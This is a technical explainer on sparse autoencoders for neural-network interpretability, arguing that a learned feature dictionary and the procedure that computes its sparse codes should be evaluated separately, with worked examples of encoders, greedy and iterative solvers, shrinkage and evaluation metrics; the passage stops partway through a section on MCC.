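# Judging a learned feature dictionary separately from the procedure that assigns its activations

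## What are a feature dictionary and a code, and why are they usually scored together?

A neural network processes its input in layers. At each layer, a language model produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token (a word or a piece of one), and a vision model produces one for every patch of the image. Individual entries in the vector are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for units that are easier to interpret, often using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list.

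A feature dictionary is a list of directions, called atoms, that stays the same for every input. A code is a list of coefficients, most of them zero, that gives the amount of each atom in one activation vector, so it changes from input to input. Most evaluations give the dictionary and code a single combined score, although the codes can be bad even when the dictionary is good, and a flawed dictionary can still support an accurate reconstruction.

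### More features than dimensions

Adding up directions makes sense only if the network itself stores concepts as directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version that covers only some concepts. They find support for the weak version in the success of simple linear classifiers and in experiments that change a model's behaviour by adding one direction to its activations. They also list many counterexamples to the strong version.

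The superposition hypothesis is that networks store many more than n features in a vector with n entries, by giving the features directions that are almost perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives the geometric reason why they could. An n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, features interfere with each other: when one is active, the features that overlap with it look slightly active too. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

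How accurately such features can be recovered depends on the decoding method. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which two features, f1 and f2, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension and the network stores only h = f1 − f2. Suppose a decoder estimates f1 as the positive part of h and f2 as the positive part of −h. It is wrong only when both features are on, because h is then 0 and both look absent. If each feature is on independently with probability p, this decoder leaves a share p/(1−p) of each feature's variance unexplained, which is about 5% when p is 0.05 and shrinks as the features get rarer. The best linear decoder leaves half the variance unexplained however rare the features are. Both decoders use the same stored directions, so the difference comes entirely from the decoding method.

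Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. It predicts neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and researchers find such neurons everywhere, but they can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Finding interpretable features with dictionary methods doesn't settle the matter either, because these methods can find them without superposition. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), for instance, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. This shows that a dictionary with roughly eight times as many atoms as dimensions can be useful, but leaves open whether the network itself uses 4,000 separate features.

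### Two jobs in one network

The underlying model is x ≈ Dz, where x is an activation vector with n entries. The dictionary D is a matrix with n rows and one column per atom, usually with many more columns than rows. The code z has one entry per atom. The atoms with non-zero entries form the code's support, and the average size of the support over many inputs is called L0. The formula predates its use on language models. Barez and colleagues trace it to neuroscientists who decomposed natural images in the 1990s and to signal-processing work from the same period.

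The first of the two problems is to find the code z for a vector x, given a dictionary D. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) formulates this as a search for the code that brings Dz closest to x while using at most k atoms. Finding the exact answer is generally infeasible because there are too many possible combinations of atoms to search, so practical methods approximate it. Any method that computes a code from x and D is an inference procedure.

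Dictionary learning is harder than inference with a known dictionary because it must find a dictionary D that gives good sparse codes for a whole collection of activation vectors. Classical methods alternate between computing codes for the current dictionary and adjusting the dictionary to reduce the remaining error, so dictionary learning includes inference. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) makes the same point but stresses that the two tasks are distinct. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes two guarantees, either of which can hold without the other: that the data determine the dictionary, and that, once the dictionary is known, each activation vector determines its code.

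An SAE does both jobs in one network. Its encoder computes the code in a single pass:

z = σ(Wx + b)

W is a matrix of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and σ is a simple rule that zeroes most of the result. A ReLU sets every negative number to zero; a TopK rule keeps the k largest numbers and drops the rest. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector:

x̂ = Dz + b′

The decoder's weights are the dictionary, D. The encoder has its own matrix, W, and the general design does not require W to match D. The dictionary remains complete without the encoder and can be used with any other inference procedure.

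In the standard recipe, training adjusts all these weights together to make one quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, and λ sets the weight of that sum. Counting the non-zero coefficients would be closer to what researchers want, but the count almost never changes when the weights change slightly, so it gives training no signal. With the sum, training could lower the penalty by halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every atom, without reducing the number of non-zero coefficients. Designers usually hold every atom at length one to prevent this.

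SAEs use an encoder for speed. Barez and colleagues note that solving a new optimisation problem for every activation vector does not scale to modern language models, whereas an encoder needs one matrix multiplication and a threshold. Nelson and colleagues put SAE training runs for the largest models at billions of tokens.

The single score comes from how SAEs are trained. Training minimises one error that depends on both the encoder and the dictionary, and adjusts both to reduce it. Evaluation then measures roughly what training optimised. According to Nelson and colleagues, most work on SAEs has gone into lowering the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a recent example, covers SAEs with dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 atoms for the language model Qwen3-1.7B. It plots two measures against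 L0: explained variance, which is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the reconstruction captures, and the change in the language model's own prediction loss. The paper includes the loss measure because it captures how reconstruction errors affect the model's performance, which explained variance misses. But both measures depend on the reconstruction that the encoder and dictionary produce together, so neither scores the dictionary separately.

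Scoring the dictionary and code together is a fair test for someone who plans to use an SAE as is, including its encoder. But many uses depend on one part more than the other. In steering, a researcher changes a model's behaviour by adding an atom to its activations, so the atom has to point in the right direction. A monitor that raises an alarm when a certain feature is active depends on that feature having the right coefficient on each input.

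### A correct dictionary with a wrong code

Three atoms in a plane are enough to pull the two apart:

a1 = (1, 0), a2 = (0.6, 0.8), a3 = (0, 1)

Suppose these are the true feature directions and the SAE has learned them perfectly. On some input the network has feature 1 active at strength 1.0 and feature 2 at strength 0.5, so the activation vector is

x = 1.0·a1 + 0.5·a2 = (1.3, 0.4).

Three different two-atom codes rebuild this vector exactly.

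| Coefficients on a1, a2, a3 | Rebuilt vector | Sum of absolute coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.5, 0 (the true code) | (1.3, 0.4) | 1.5 |
| 1.3, 0, 0.4 | (1.3, 0.4) | 1.7 |
| 0, 2.17, −1.33 (rounded) | (1.3, 0.4) | 3.5 |

An SAE with a ReLU cannot produce the bottom row because it never outputs a negative coefficient. The middle row has zero reconstruction error and uses two atoms, as the true code does, so no measure built from reconstruction and L0 can distinguish the two. Anyone who read the features off the middle row would conclude that feature 3 was present and feature 2 absent, when the reverse is true.

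The sparsity penalty is lower for the true code here (1.5 against 1.7), but only by luck. If the network had instead activated feature 1 at 1.3 and feature 3 at 0.4, the activation vector would still have been (1.3, 0.4), and the penalty would still have been lower for the code in the top row, which would now be wrong. An inference procedure given only x and D must return the same code in both situations, so it cannot be right in both, even with better optimisation.

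The middle code in the example doesn't use a2, so replacing a2 with any other direction would still give a perfect reconstruction. In a plane, any two atoms that are not parallel can rebuild every vector, so a perfect score on two-atom codes is no evidence that the third atom is right.

The trouble arises because a2 is a mixture of the other two atoms, with a2 = 0.6·a1 + 0.8·a3. Such a set of vectors is called linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them, with coefficients that are not all zero, equals the zero vector. Suppose two different codes, each with at most k atoms, rebuild the same x. Their difference involves at most 2k atoms and rebuilds the zero vector, so those atoms are linearly dependent. Hence, if no set of 2k or fewer atoms is linearly dependent, a vector has at most one code with k or fewer atoms. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions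 of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, state this result using the spark, which is the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. A vector has at most one code with fewer than half that many atoms.

In n dimensions, any n + 1 vectors are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most n + 1. In a plane, the spark is therefore at most three, and only one-atom codes can be guaranteed to be unique. Guaranteeing that two-atom codes are unique would require every set of four atoms to be linearly independent, which takes at least four dimensions.

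Real activation vectors have many more entries. If the entries of D were random draws from a bell curve, the spark would almost surely reach its maximum, and codes with up to n/2 atoms would be unique. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give 4,096 entries as a typical width for a transformer (the standard design for language models), so the limit would be 2,048 atoms, many more than SAEs normally use on one token. I would not rely much on this figure, though, because an SAE's atoms are learned in training and may well overlap more than random ones. The spark of a large dictionary is also typically impossible to compute. And reconstruction in practice is never exact, so two quite different codes can have nearly the same error even when the atoms are only close to dependent.

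Nelson and colleagues prove that a version of the problem remains when such error is allowed. They construct a dictionary for which every continuous encoder that meets a given error tolerance has an alternative that also meets it but picks different atoms on a non-negligible share of inputs. Because they built this dictionary for the proof, the theorem does not show that trained SAEs have the same defect, and they describe that question as poorly understood. The theorem does show that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. They also cite earlier work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs with the same dictionary gave very different codes for the same data.

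Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind presented the separation of dictionary and inference to SAE researchers in a note on replacing the encoder of a trained SAE, which appeared as part of Nanda's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024). Anyone who separates the two has to ask whether a low or high joint score is due to the dictionary or the inference procedure.

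## How are codes computed once the dictionary is fixed, and where does a one-pass encoder fall short?

The alternative to an SAE's one-pass encoder is a per-input solver, which runs a separate optimisation for each activation vector. The two can give different codes even in the small example of atoms in a plane. The example first uses only a1 = (1, 0) and a2 = (0.6, 0.8), leaving out a3. The activation vector x = (1.3, 0.4) has the true code (1.0, 0.5).

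The simplest way to look for a feature is to take the inner product of its atom with x, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. For an atom of length one, this measures how far x extends in the atom's direction:

a1·x = 1.3

a2·x = 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.1

Both inner products are too high because the atoms overlap (a1·a2 = 0.6), so each includes part of the other feature. Feature 1 gets 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.3, and feature 2, the weaker one, gets 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.1, more than twice its true strength. Used as a code, (1.3, 1.1) reconstructs the vector as (1.96, 0.88), with a squared error of 0.666.

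### One pass: ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK

An SAE's encoder computes u = Wx + b and then sets most entries of u to zero. ReLU keeps the positive entries, and TopK keeps the k largest. A third common rule, JumpReLU, keeps an entry u_i only if it exceeds a threshold θ_i.

Training sets W and b to make the loss small on average. The encoder then applies them once to each new activation vector, with no further optimisation and no second step to correct a mistake.

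*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) uses a toy model to illustrate a weakness of the plain ReLU that the JumpReLU threshold addresses. When a feature is absent, its entry in u is often small but positive, so a ReLU keeps it. Lowering the offset b would remove these false positives, but it would also reduce the feature's coefficient by the same amount whenever the feature is present. A separate threshold removes the small values and leaves the large ones unchanged.

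Thresholds are awkward to train because a tiny change in θ almost never changes the loss on a given input. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate how the average loss would change, using the inputs whose values fall close to the threshold. This lets them penalise the number of active atoms directly. TopK needs no penalty because its rule already limits the number of active atoms.

According to *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), JumpReLU needs extensive tuning to reach a chosen level of sparsity, whereas TopK lets the designer set it directly. BatchTopK limits the number of active atoms across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more atoms than others. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) treats BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the leading designs, and converts a trained BatchTopK encoder to a JumpReLU encoder with one threshold for all atoms.

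None of these rules corrects for the overlap between a1 and a2. If the encoder's weights are the atoms themselves, TopK with k = 2 returns (1.3, 1.1), and a JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.2 returns (1.3, 0).

But training is free to choose other weights. With only two atoms, a linear encoder can be exact:

w1 = (1, −0.75), w2 = (0, 1.25)

These rows give w1·x = 1.0 and w2·x = 0.5, and they also give the correct activations for every other combination of the two features. Because w1 is perpendicular to a2 and w2 is perpendicular to a1, each row's output depends only on its own feature. Overlap alone therefore doesn't prevent a one-pass encoder from computing the correct codes.

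The difficulty arises when there are more atoms than dimensions. With a3 = (0, 1) back in the dictionary, the second row gives w2·a3 = 1.25, so the encoder activates feature 2 when only feature 3 is present. No other choice of w2 fixes this. To ignore features 1 and 3 at every strength, w2 needs inner products of zero or less with both a1 and a3. Since a2 = 0.6·a1 + 0.8·a3, its inner product with a2 would then also be zero or less, and the encoder would miss feature 2. Adding a threshold doesn't help either, because a strong enough feature 3 exceeds any threshold.

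TopK compares atoms with each other, which helps when only one feature is active because the largest raw inner product then belongs to the right atom. It can fail when two features are active. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, the raw inner products with a1, a2 and a3 are 1, 1.4 and 1, so a2 has the largest even though feature 2 is inactive.

### Greedy solvers: matching pursuit and its refinements

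Matching pursuit adds atoms one at a time. It keeps track of the residual r, the part of x that the code does not yet explain, which is x itself at the start. Each step does three things:

1. Find the atom a_j with the largest inner product with r.
2. Add a_j·r to the coefficient z_j.
3. Subtract (a_j·r)a_j from r.

With a1 and a2 as the dictionary, the first step picks a1, gives it a coefficient of 1.3 and leaves the residual (0, 0.4). The inner product of a2 with this residual is 0.32, so the code after two steps is (1.3, 0.32). The second coefficient is too low because the first includes part of feature 2's contribution. Each step lowers the squared error by the square of the coefficient it adds, from 1.85 at the start to 0.16 and then to 0.0576.

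Matching pursuit aims for the smallest squared error that k atoms can achieve, but it takes the best single step each time, which need not lead to the best set of k atoms. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) builds an SAE with matching pursuit as its encoder and proves that the residual never grows and that, after each step, it is perpendicular to the atom just chosen. In the example, the residual after two steps is perpendicular to a2 but not to a1, so some error can still be removed.

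Barin-Pacela and colleagues are nearly right that the method never revises a coefficient. The exception is that the classical version can select the same atom twice. It ranks atoms by the absolute value of the inner product, so in a third step it could select a1 again and lower its coefficient from 1.3 to 1.108, but that step could have added a new atom instead. The version in Costa and colleagues' SAE ranks atoms by the signed inner product, so it would not select a1 again, because a1's inner product is negative (−0.192).

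Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) chooses atoms in the same way but recomputes all their coefficients after each choice. If S is the set of chosen atoms and D_S contains only those columns of the dictionary, the update is

z_S = the coefficients that minimise ‖x − D_S z_S‖²

which is an ordinary least-squares fit. In the example, OMP picks a1 and then a2, as before, and the refit gives the true code (1.0, 0.5) with no error. It can revise coefficients at every step, but it cannot drop an atom. If features 1 and 3 are both on at strength 1, it starts with a2 and keeps it. CoSaMP, a related method, adds a pruning step that can remove atoms.

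The refit is the expensive part on a graphics processor, because it means solving a small system of equations for every activation vector at every step. Gradient pursuit replaces the exact refit with one move in the right direction:

z_S ← z_S + αv, where v = D_Sᵀr

The vector v holds the inner products of the chosen atoms with the residual r, which the solver has already computed to choose an atom. With c = D_S v, the best step size α is (r·c)/(c·c). For SAE dictionaries, the solver also sets any negative coefficient to zero.

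Gradient pursuit can therefore revise coefficients, though less completely than OMP. After two steps in the example, it has the same code as matching pursuit, (1.3, 0.32), because the residual after the first step is perpendicular to a1, so the second step leaves a1's coefficient unchanged. Another step without a new atom would lower that coefficient to 1.108.

With all three atoms in the dictionary, all of these greedy methods choose the wrong features for x = (1.3, 0.4). After the first step, the residual (0, 0.4) has an inner product of 0.32 with a2 and 0.4 with a3, so the solver picks a3. The resulting code, (1.3, 0, 0.4), reconstructs x exactly, so OMP's refit does not change it.

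### Iterative solvers: ISTA and FISTA

Instead of limiting the number of atoms, a solver can use the penalty from SAE training, the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is called the L1 norm. With the dictionary fixed, it looks for the code that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

This problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a false minimum, and under mild conditions on D it has a single solution. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) interpret the penalty probabilistically in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. If the noise in x follows a bell curve and large coefficients are exponentially less likely than small ones, the solution is the most probable code.

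The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) solves the problem by repeating one update:

z ← S(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz))

The term Dᵀ(x − Dz) contains the inner product of every atom with the current residual, and η is a step size. The function S moves each coefficient towards zero by ηλ, stopping at zero. If coefficients must not be negative, S also sets negative values to zero.

With a1 and a2, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.625, the first update from zero gives (0.75, 0.625) and the second gives (0.797, 0.578). After ten updates the code is (0.923, 0.452), and it settles at (0.9375, 0.4375). The first update set feature 2's coefficient too high, and later updates moved the excess to feature 1. ISTA can make this correction because every update changes all coefficients in response to what the others already explain. It can also drop an atom from the code and bring it back later, and in both respects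 it is less constrained than the greedy solvers.

FISTA, the fast version, adds momentum. Instead of updating the latest code, it first moves a little further in the direction of the last change:

q = z_t + β_t(z_t − z_{t−1})

It then applies the ISTA update to q. The weight β_t follows a fixed schedule. The gap between the objective and its minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of iterations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say the method usually needs 100 to 300 iterations.

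With a3 put back, FISTA still returns (0.9375, 0.4375, 0), because the true code happens to have the smaller penalty.

The standard objective treats every image patch separately, although neighbouring patches often show the same object. Mencattini and colleagues use this additional evidence by adding terms that favour agreement between neighbours for one part of the code and contrast for the other. In principle, this could settle a case like (1.3, 0.4), where x alone is not enough to choose the code. If feature 2 is clearly active in the surrounding patches, the code with feature 2 becomes more plausible. Their method improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 synthetic settings, but it retrains the whole SAE, so part of the gain may come from a better dictionary.

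### From solver steps to learned layers

A one-pass encoder has the same form as the first step of ISTA. If ISTA starts from zero, its first update is S(ηDᵀx), which multiplies x by a matrix, subtracts an offset and sets negative values to zero. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that the three standard encoders are all first steps of this kind, for different sparsity rules. An L1 penalty leads to a ReLU with an offset. A penalty of λ for each active atom leads to a JumpReLU, because dropping a value u adds u²/2 to the error and keeping it adds λ to the penalty, so keeping u lowers the total only when u is above √(2λ). A hard limit of k atoms leads to TopK. In each case, the SAE replaces Dᵀ with trained weights W so that a single step gets closer to the solution.

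In all three cases the rule also forbids negative coefficients. Zhu and colleagues consider this a flaw, because a network may use the two directions of one atom for opposite concepts, such as male and female. Their encoder keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, including negative ones.

LISTA, short for learned ISTA, takes more than one step. Gregor and LeCun introduced it in 2010. It turns a fixed number of ISTA updates into the layers of a network:

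z_{t+1} = S_t(W_t z_t + B_t x)

If W_t were I − ηDᵀD (where I is the identity matrix) and B_t were ηDᵀ, each layer would be one ISTA update. LISTA instead learns both matrices, and the thresholds in S_t, separately for every layer. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that 10 to 20 layers match the quality of more than 100 FISTA iterations. Like ISTA, LISTA can raise, lower or remove any coefficient at each layer. But it has a fixed number of layers and weights fitted to its training data, so unlike FISTA it cannot keep iterating until it converges on an unusual input.

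Designers can also combine the two approaches. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026) uses a LISTA-style encoder for a first guess, then refines it with further optimisation. For a convex problem such as the L1 problem, a good first guess saves time but does not change the solution.

| Procedure | What it optimises | Can it revise earlier choices? | Steps per activation vector |
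|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass encoder | Average training loss | No | 1 |
| Matching pursuit | Error with at most k atoms, greedily | Only by choosing an atom again | k |
| OMP | Same | Coefficients yes, atoms no | k, each with a least-squares fit |
| Gradient pursuit | Same | Coefficients partly; an atom drops out only if its coefficient hits zero | k, each with a gradient move |
| FISTA | Error plus L1 penalty | Yes | About 100–300 |
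| LISTA | Same, on average over training data | Yes, until the last layer | About 10–20 layers |

Besides the number of steps, the methods differ in how much computation each step takes and how many weights it needs. For an activation vector with 2,048 entries and a dictionary of 16,384 atoms, an encoder needs about 34 million multiplications. One FISTA iteration needs about 67 million, because it multiplies by D and then by Dᵀ, so 200 iterations take roughly 400 times as much work as the encoder. A LISTA layer in its original form has a matrix W_t with one row and one column per atom, or about 268 million weights here. Ten such layers would have more weights than many of the language models that researchers study with SAEs.

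Matching pursuit needs less arithmetic per step, since a solver that stores a table of overlaps between atoms can update all inner products with little computation. But its steps must run one after another, which makes poor use of a graphics processor. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reports that an encoder handled about 1.8 million tokens per second and orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) about 13,000 on the same type of processor. At those speeds, a billion tokens would take the encoder about nine minutes and OMP about 21 hours. Mendoza-Smith therefore recommends the encoder for live use and OMP for offline analysis.

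### The amortisation gap

An encoder is a form of amortised inference: training pays the cost of optimisation once, and every later input benefits. The price is that the encoder's codes may be worse than the best codes available for the same dictionary. This shortfall is the amortisation gap. One way to measure it is to compare the value of the objective, here the squared error plus the L1 penalty, for the encoder's code and for the best code:

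gap(x) = F(encoder's code) − lowest possible F

In the two-atom example with λ = 0.1, the minimum of F is 0.144. The raw inner products (1.3, 1.1) give F = 0.573, so an encoder that returned them would have a gap of 0.429.

Researchers also use "gap" for the difference in how well two procedures recover the true code, and this measure can disagree with the one based on the objective. The exact linear encoder for a1 and a2 returns the true code (1.0, 0.5), so it has no gap in recovery. But the true code scores 0.150 on the objective, slightly worse than the optimum, so the encoder has a small gap in the objective, which it could close only by becoming less accurate. Nobody knows the true code for a language model's activations, so a gap reported there is always relative to some solver and some objective.

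O'Neill and colleagues prove that an SAE's encoder must have a gap even where perfect recovery is possible. Let m be the number of features and n the number of entries in an activation vector. Their theorem assumes that:

- there are more features than entries, so m is larger than n;
- codes have at most k non-zero coefficients, with k at least 2, and every combination of that size can occur;
- n is at least k·log(m/k), and the dictionary has the restricted isometry property, meaning that it roughly preserves the length of every sparse code.

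Given the last assumption, compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, guarantees that a suitable algorithm can find the true code, up to the sign of each coefficient. So if an encoder fails under these conditions, the input contained the necessary information but the encoder could not extract it.

The proof, in their Appendix A, compares single features with pairs. This sketch of it assumes non-negative coefficients and an encoder with a ReLU and no offsets. Let G_ij be the inner product of the encoder's row w_i with atom a_j. This is the value the encoder computes for feature i, before the ReLU, when only feature j is active, at strength 1.

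1. When feature i is active alone, its coefficient must be 1, so G_ii = 1.
2. When another feature j is active alone, the coefficient of feature i must be 0. The ReLU removes negative values, so G_ij may be zero or negative.
3. When i and j are active together, the encoder computes 1 + G_ij for feature i, because the linear map simply adds up the contributions. The right answer is still 1, so G_ij must be exactly 0.

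The table G therefore has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so its m rows are independent. But G is the product WD, and the encoder's input has only n entries, so G can have at most n independent rows. Since n is smaller than m, no encoder can meet all the requirements.

The third step of the proof shows that the encoder can correct for overlap only by subtracting a fixed amount, whether or not the overlapping feature is active. A negative G_ij is harmless when feature i is absent, because the ReLU sets the negative result to zero, but it lowers feature i's coefficient when the feature is present. Matching pursuit and FISTA subtract only the contributions of atoms that are already in the code. The proof is written for a ReLU, but the third step applies equally to JumpReLU and TopK because they leave the values they keep unchanged. O'Neill and colleagues note that the theorem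 also extends to encoders with offsets, and in their synthetic experiments adding offsets made no significant difference to SAEs.

### How much does the theorem tell us about real SAEs?

The theorem rules out an encoder that is exact for every sparse code, but it does not give the size of the error. It is consistent both with an encoder that is slightly wrong on a few rare combinations and with one that is badly wrong on most inputs.

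The size of the error depends on how much the atoms overlap. Suppose that 20 features are active at strength 1 and that no two atoms have an inner product above 0.05 in absolute value. In the worst case, the other 19 features all shift the inner product for one feature in the same direction, and the total error is 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, nearly as large as the feature itself. If every overlap had a magnitude of 0.05 and a random sign, the errors would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.22, which a threshold could easily handle. Costa and colleagues note that theory guarantees recovery in one step only when the atoms overlap little, and they argue that concepts in natural data may well overlap a lot.

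This difference between the worst case and the typical case also reconciles the theorem with earlier proofs by Rangamani and colleagues (2018) and Nguyen and colleagues (2019) that simple autoencoders can recover sparse codes. As O'Neill and colleagues explain in their Appendix B, those proofs assume that the encoder starts close to the true dictionary and that codes come from a particular random distribution. Even then, they guarantee only approximate recovery of typical codes, with high probability. The theorem concerns exact recovery of all codes in a single pass, so it does not apply to networks with several layers, such as LISTA.

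Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite a comparison for a network that represents a million features, with 100 active at once. Ignoring constant factors, non-linear methods can recover the code from about 920 dimensions, whereas a purely linear readout needs about 20,000. The typical width of 4,096 is enough for the non-linear methods but far too small for the linear readout. An SAE's encoder applies a threshold after its linear step, so it falls between the two and neither figure applies to it directly.

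Solvers also have limits. Mendoza-Smith studies SAEs whose atoms each have only a few non-zero entries, and proves that under one condition a code with k atoms is unique. Guaranteeing that OMP finds this code requires a separate, stronger condition, which becomes harder to meet as k grows. He does not claim that his trained SAEs meet either condition, and checking the restricted isometry property for a large dictionary is computationally infeasible. A solver that is better than a one-pass encoder in theory may therefore still return the wrong features on real activations. Whether it improves results there has to be tested, and whether the network uses the features it finds is a separate question.

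### Shrinkage

An L1 penalty causes a different kind of error. In the two-atom example, FISTA found the right atoms but converged to the code (0.9375, 0.4375) instead of (1.0, 0.5). More iterations would not help, because this code is the exact solution of the L1-penalized problem.

For one atom of length one with a true coefficient s, the objective is ½(s − z)² + λz, where z is the estimated coefficient. Lowering z slightly from s barely increases the error, which grows with the square of the change, but it reduces the penalty at a steady rate. The best coefficient is therefore z = s − λ, which makes every coefficient too low and removes any feature weaker than λ.

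With several atoms, the amount of shrinkage depends on how much the atoms overlap. In the example, both coefficients fall by 0.0625, which is 6% of the stronger one and 12.5% of the weaker. If λ rose to 0.8, feature 2's coefficient would fall to zero and feature 1's would drop to half its true strength. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that the penalty rewards this kind of shrinkage even when the correct support is known.

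SAEs trained with an L1 penalty have the same problem, since training rewards the encoder for underestimating activations. The decoder can't compensate by making the atoms longer, because designers fix their length at one. O'Neill and colleagues trace the effect to Tibshirani's 1996 work on L1-penalised regression and credit Wright and Sharkey (2024) with identifying it in SAEs.

Even a perfect solver for the L1 problem shrinks coefficients, so shrinkage is separate from the amortisation gap. Remedies either change the objective or choose the atoms separately from estimating their coefficients. TopK has no penalty, and JumpReLU, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues train it, penalises the number of active atoms rather than the size of their coefficients. Gated SAEs, an earlier design, use one part of the encoder to decide which atoms are active and another to estimate their coefficients. A solver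 can also use the L1 problem only to choose atoms and then refit their coefficients by least squares, as OMP does. In the example, the refit turns (0.9375, 0.4375) into (1.0, 0.5), but this works only because FISTA had chosen the right atoms.

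## Which metrics judge the dictionary, which judge the codes, and which mix them?

An encoder can pick the wrong features or shrink their coefficients even when every atom is right, so a low score is hard to interpret until we know whether the metric depends on the dictionary, the codes, or both. We can test any metric by changing either the atoms or the codes while holding the other fixed. If the score never changes, the metric depends only on the part we held fixed. Many common metrics would give different scores in both tests.

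These experiments show what a metric is calculated from, but a bad score can have another cause. If the atoms point in the wrong directions, even a perfect solver returns the wrong coefficients, so a metric that uses only the codes can be low because of the dictionary.

### Reconstruction metrics

Explained variance and the language model's loss both depend on the reconstruction, so they change with either part. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turn the loss into a score called loss recovered, one of eight evaluations that they ran on more than 200 SAEs. They run the model with the reconstruction in place of x and measure its loss at predicting the next token:

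loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H_orig)

H_orig is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss when the reconstruction replaces x, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace x. If these were 3.0, 3.2 and 10, the score would be 6.8/7, or 97%. Because zeros raise the loss so much, the score can stay close to 100% even when the reconstruction raises the loss noticeably.

The 2026 release of SAEs for Qwen3 models shows how hard such scores are to interpret. In one attention layer of Qwen3-1.7B, the SAE with 65,000 atoms had unusually low explained variance at both sparsity levels. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that the larger dictionary split features into finer and less consistent pieces, or that it was harder to optimise. A poor encoder on a good dictionary would also lower explained variance. The two joint metrics in the release cannot distinguish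 these explanations, but running a solver on the same dictionary could help.

### Splitting the reconstruction error

In principle, the reconstruction error divides exactly into two parts. Let ẑ be the code that an inference procedure returns, with at most k atoms, and let E_k(x, D) be the smallest squared error that any code with at most k atoms can reach with dictionary D. Then

‖x − Dẑ‖² = E_k(x, D) + [‖x − Dẑ‖² − E_k(x, D)]

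The first term is the same for every inference procedure. The bracketed term is the excess due to the procedure in use, and it is never negative.

In the earlier example, with atoms a1 = (1, 0) and a2 = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation vector x = (1.3, 0.4), the raw inner products gave a code with a squared error of 0.666. Two atoms can rebuild x exactly, so for k = 2 the first term is zero and the whole error is excess. For k = 1, the best code uses a1 alone and leaves an error of 0.16. A TopK encoder that keeps only the largest inner product finds this code, so its excess is zero. The remaining error comes from limiting the code to one atom when two features are active, not from a bad dictionary, since both atoms are correct.

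Mencattini and colleagues point out that an encoder returns optimal codes only if its architecture can express them and it is trained well enough to produce them. A large excess could therefore come from the one-pass design or from too little training.

Computing the first term requires finding the best k-atom code, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every dictionary. In Mendoza-Smith's main experiments, for example, each code uses 64 of 4,096 atoms, which allows about 10¹⁴² combinations.

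A solver can only give an upper bound on the lowest unexplained variance possible with a given dictionary and k. Suppose an encoder leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, and OMP leaves 16% with the same dictionary and k. The lowest possible figure is then at most 16%, so the encoder's excess is at least 4 percentage points. If a better solver later reaches 12%, the excess is at least 8 points, although the SAE has not changed. For a fair comparison, the solver must have the same constraints as the encoder. If only the solver can use negative coefficients, part of the difference comes from that mismatch.

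Even if the first term were exactly zero, the atoms could still be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary that stores every activation vector as its own atom. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly but explain nothing about the network. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a less extreme case, in which SAEs trained on synthetic data with known features reached very low error although only a small minority of those features had a distinct atom pointing closely in their direction. The atoms had spread out evenly enough to reconstruct the data well, and the sparsity penalty turned them towards the true features only slowly and incompletely.

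### Two measures called MCC

With synthetic data, researchers can compare both parts directly with the truth. The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), but papers use this name for two different measures. O'Neill and colleagues use one formula for both:

MCC = (1/d) Σ |c_ij|

The sum runs over d matched pairs of a true feature i and a learned feature j. A matching algorithm chooses the pairs, using each feature at most once, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The two measures differ in what c_ij compares:

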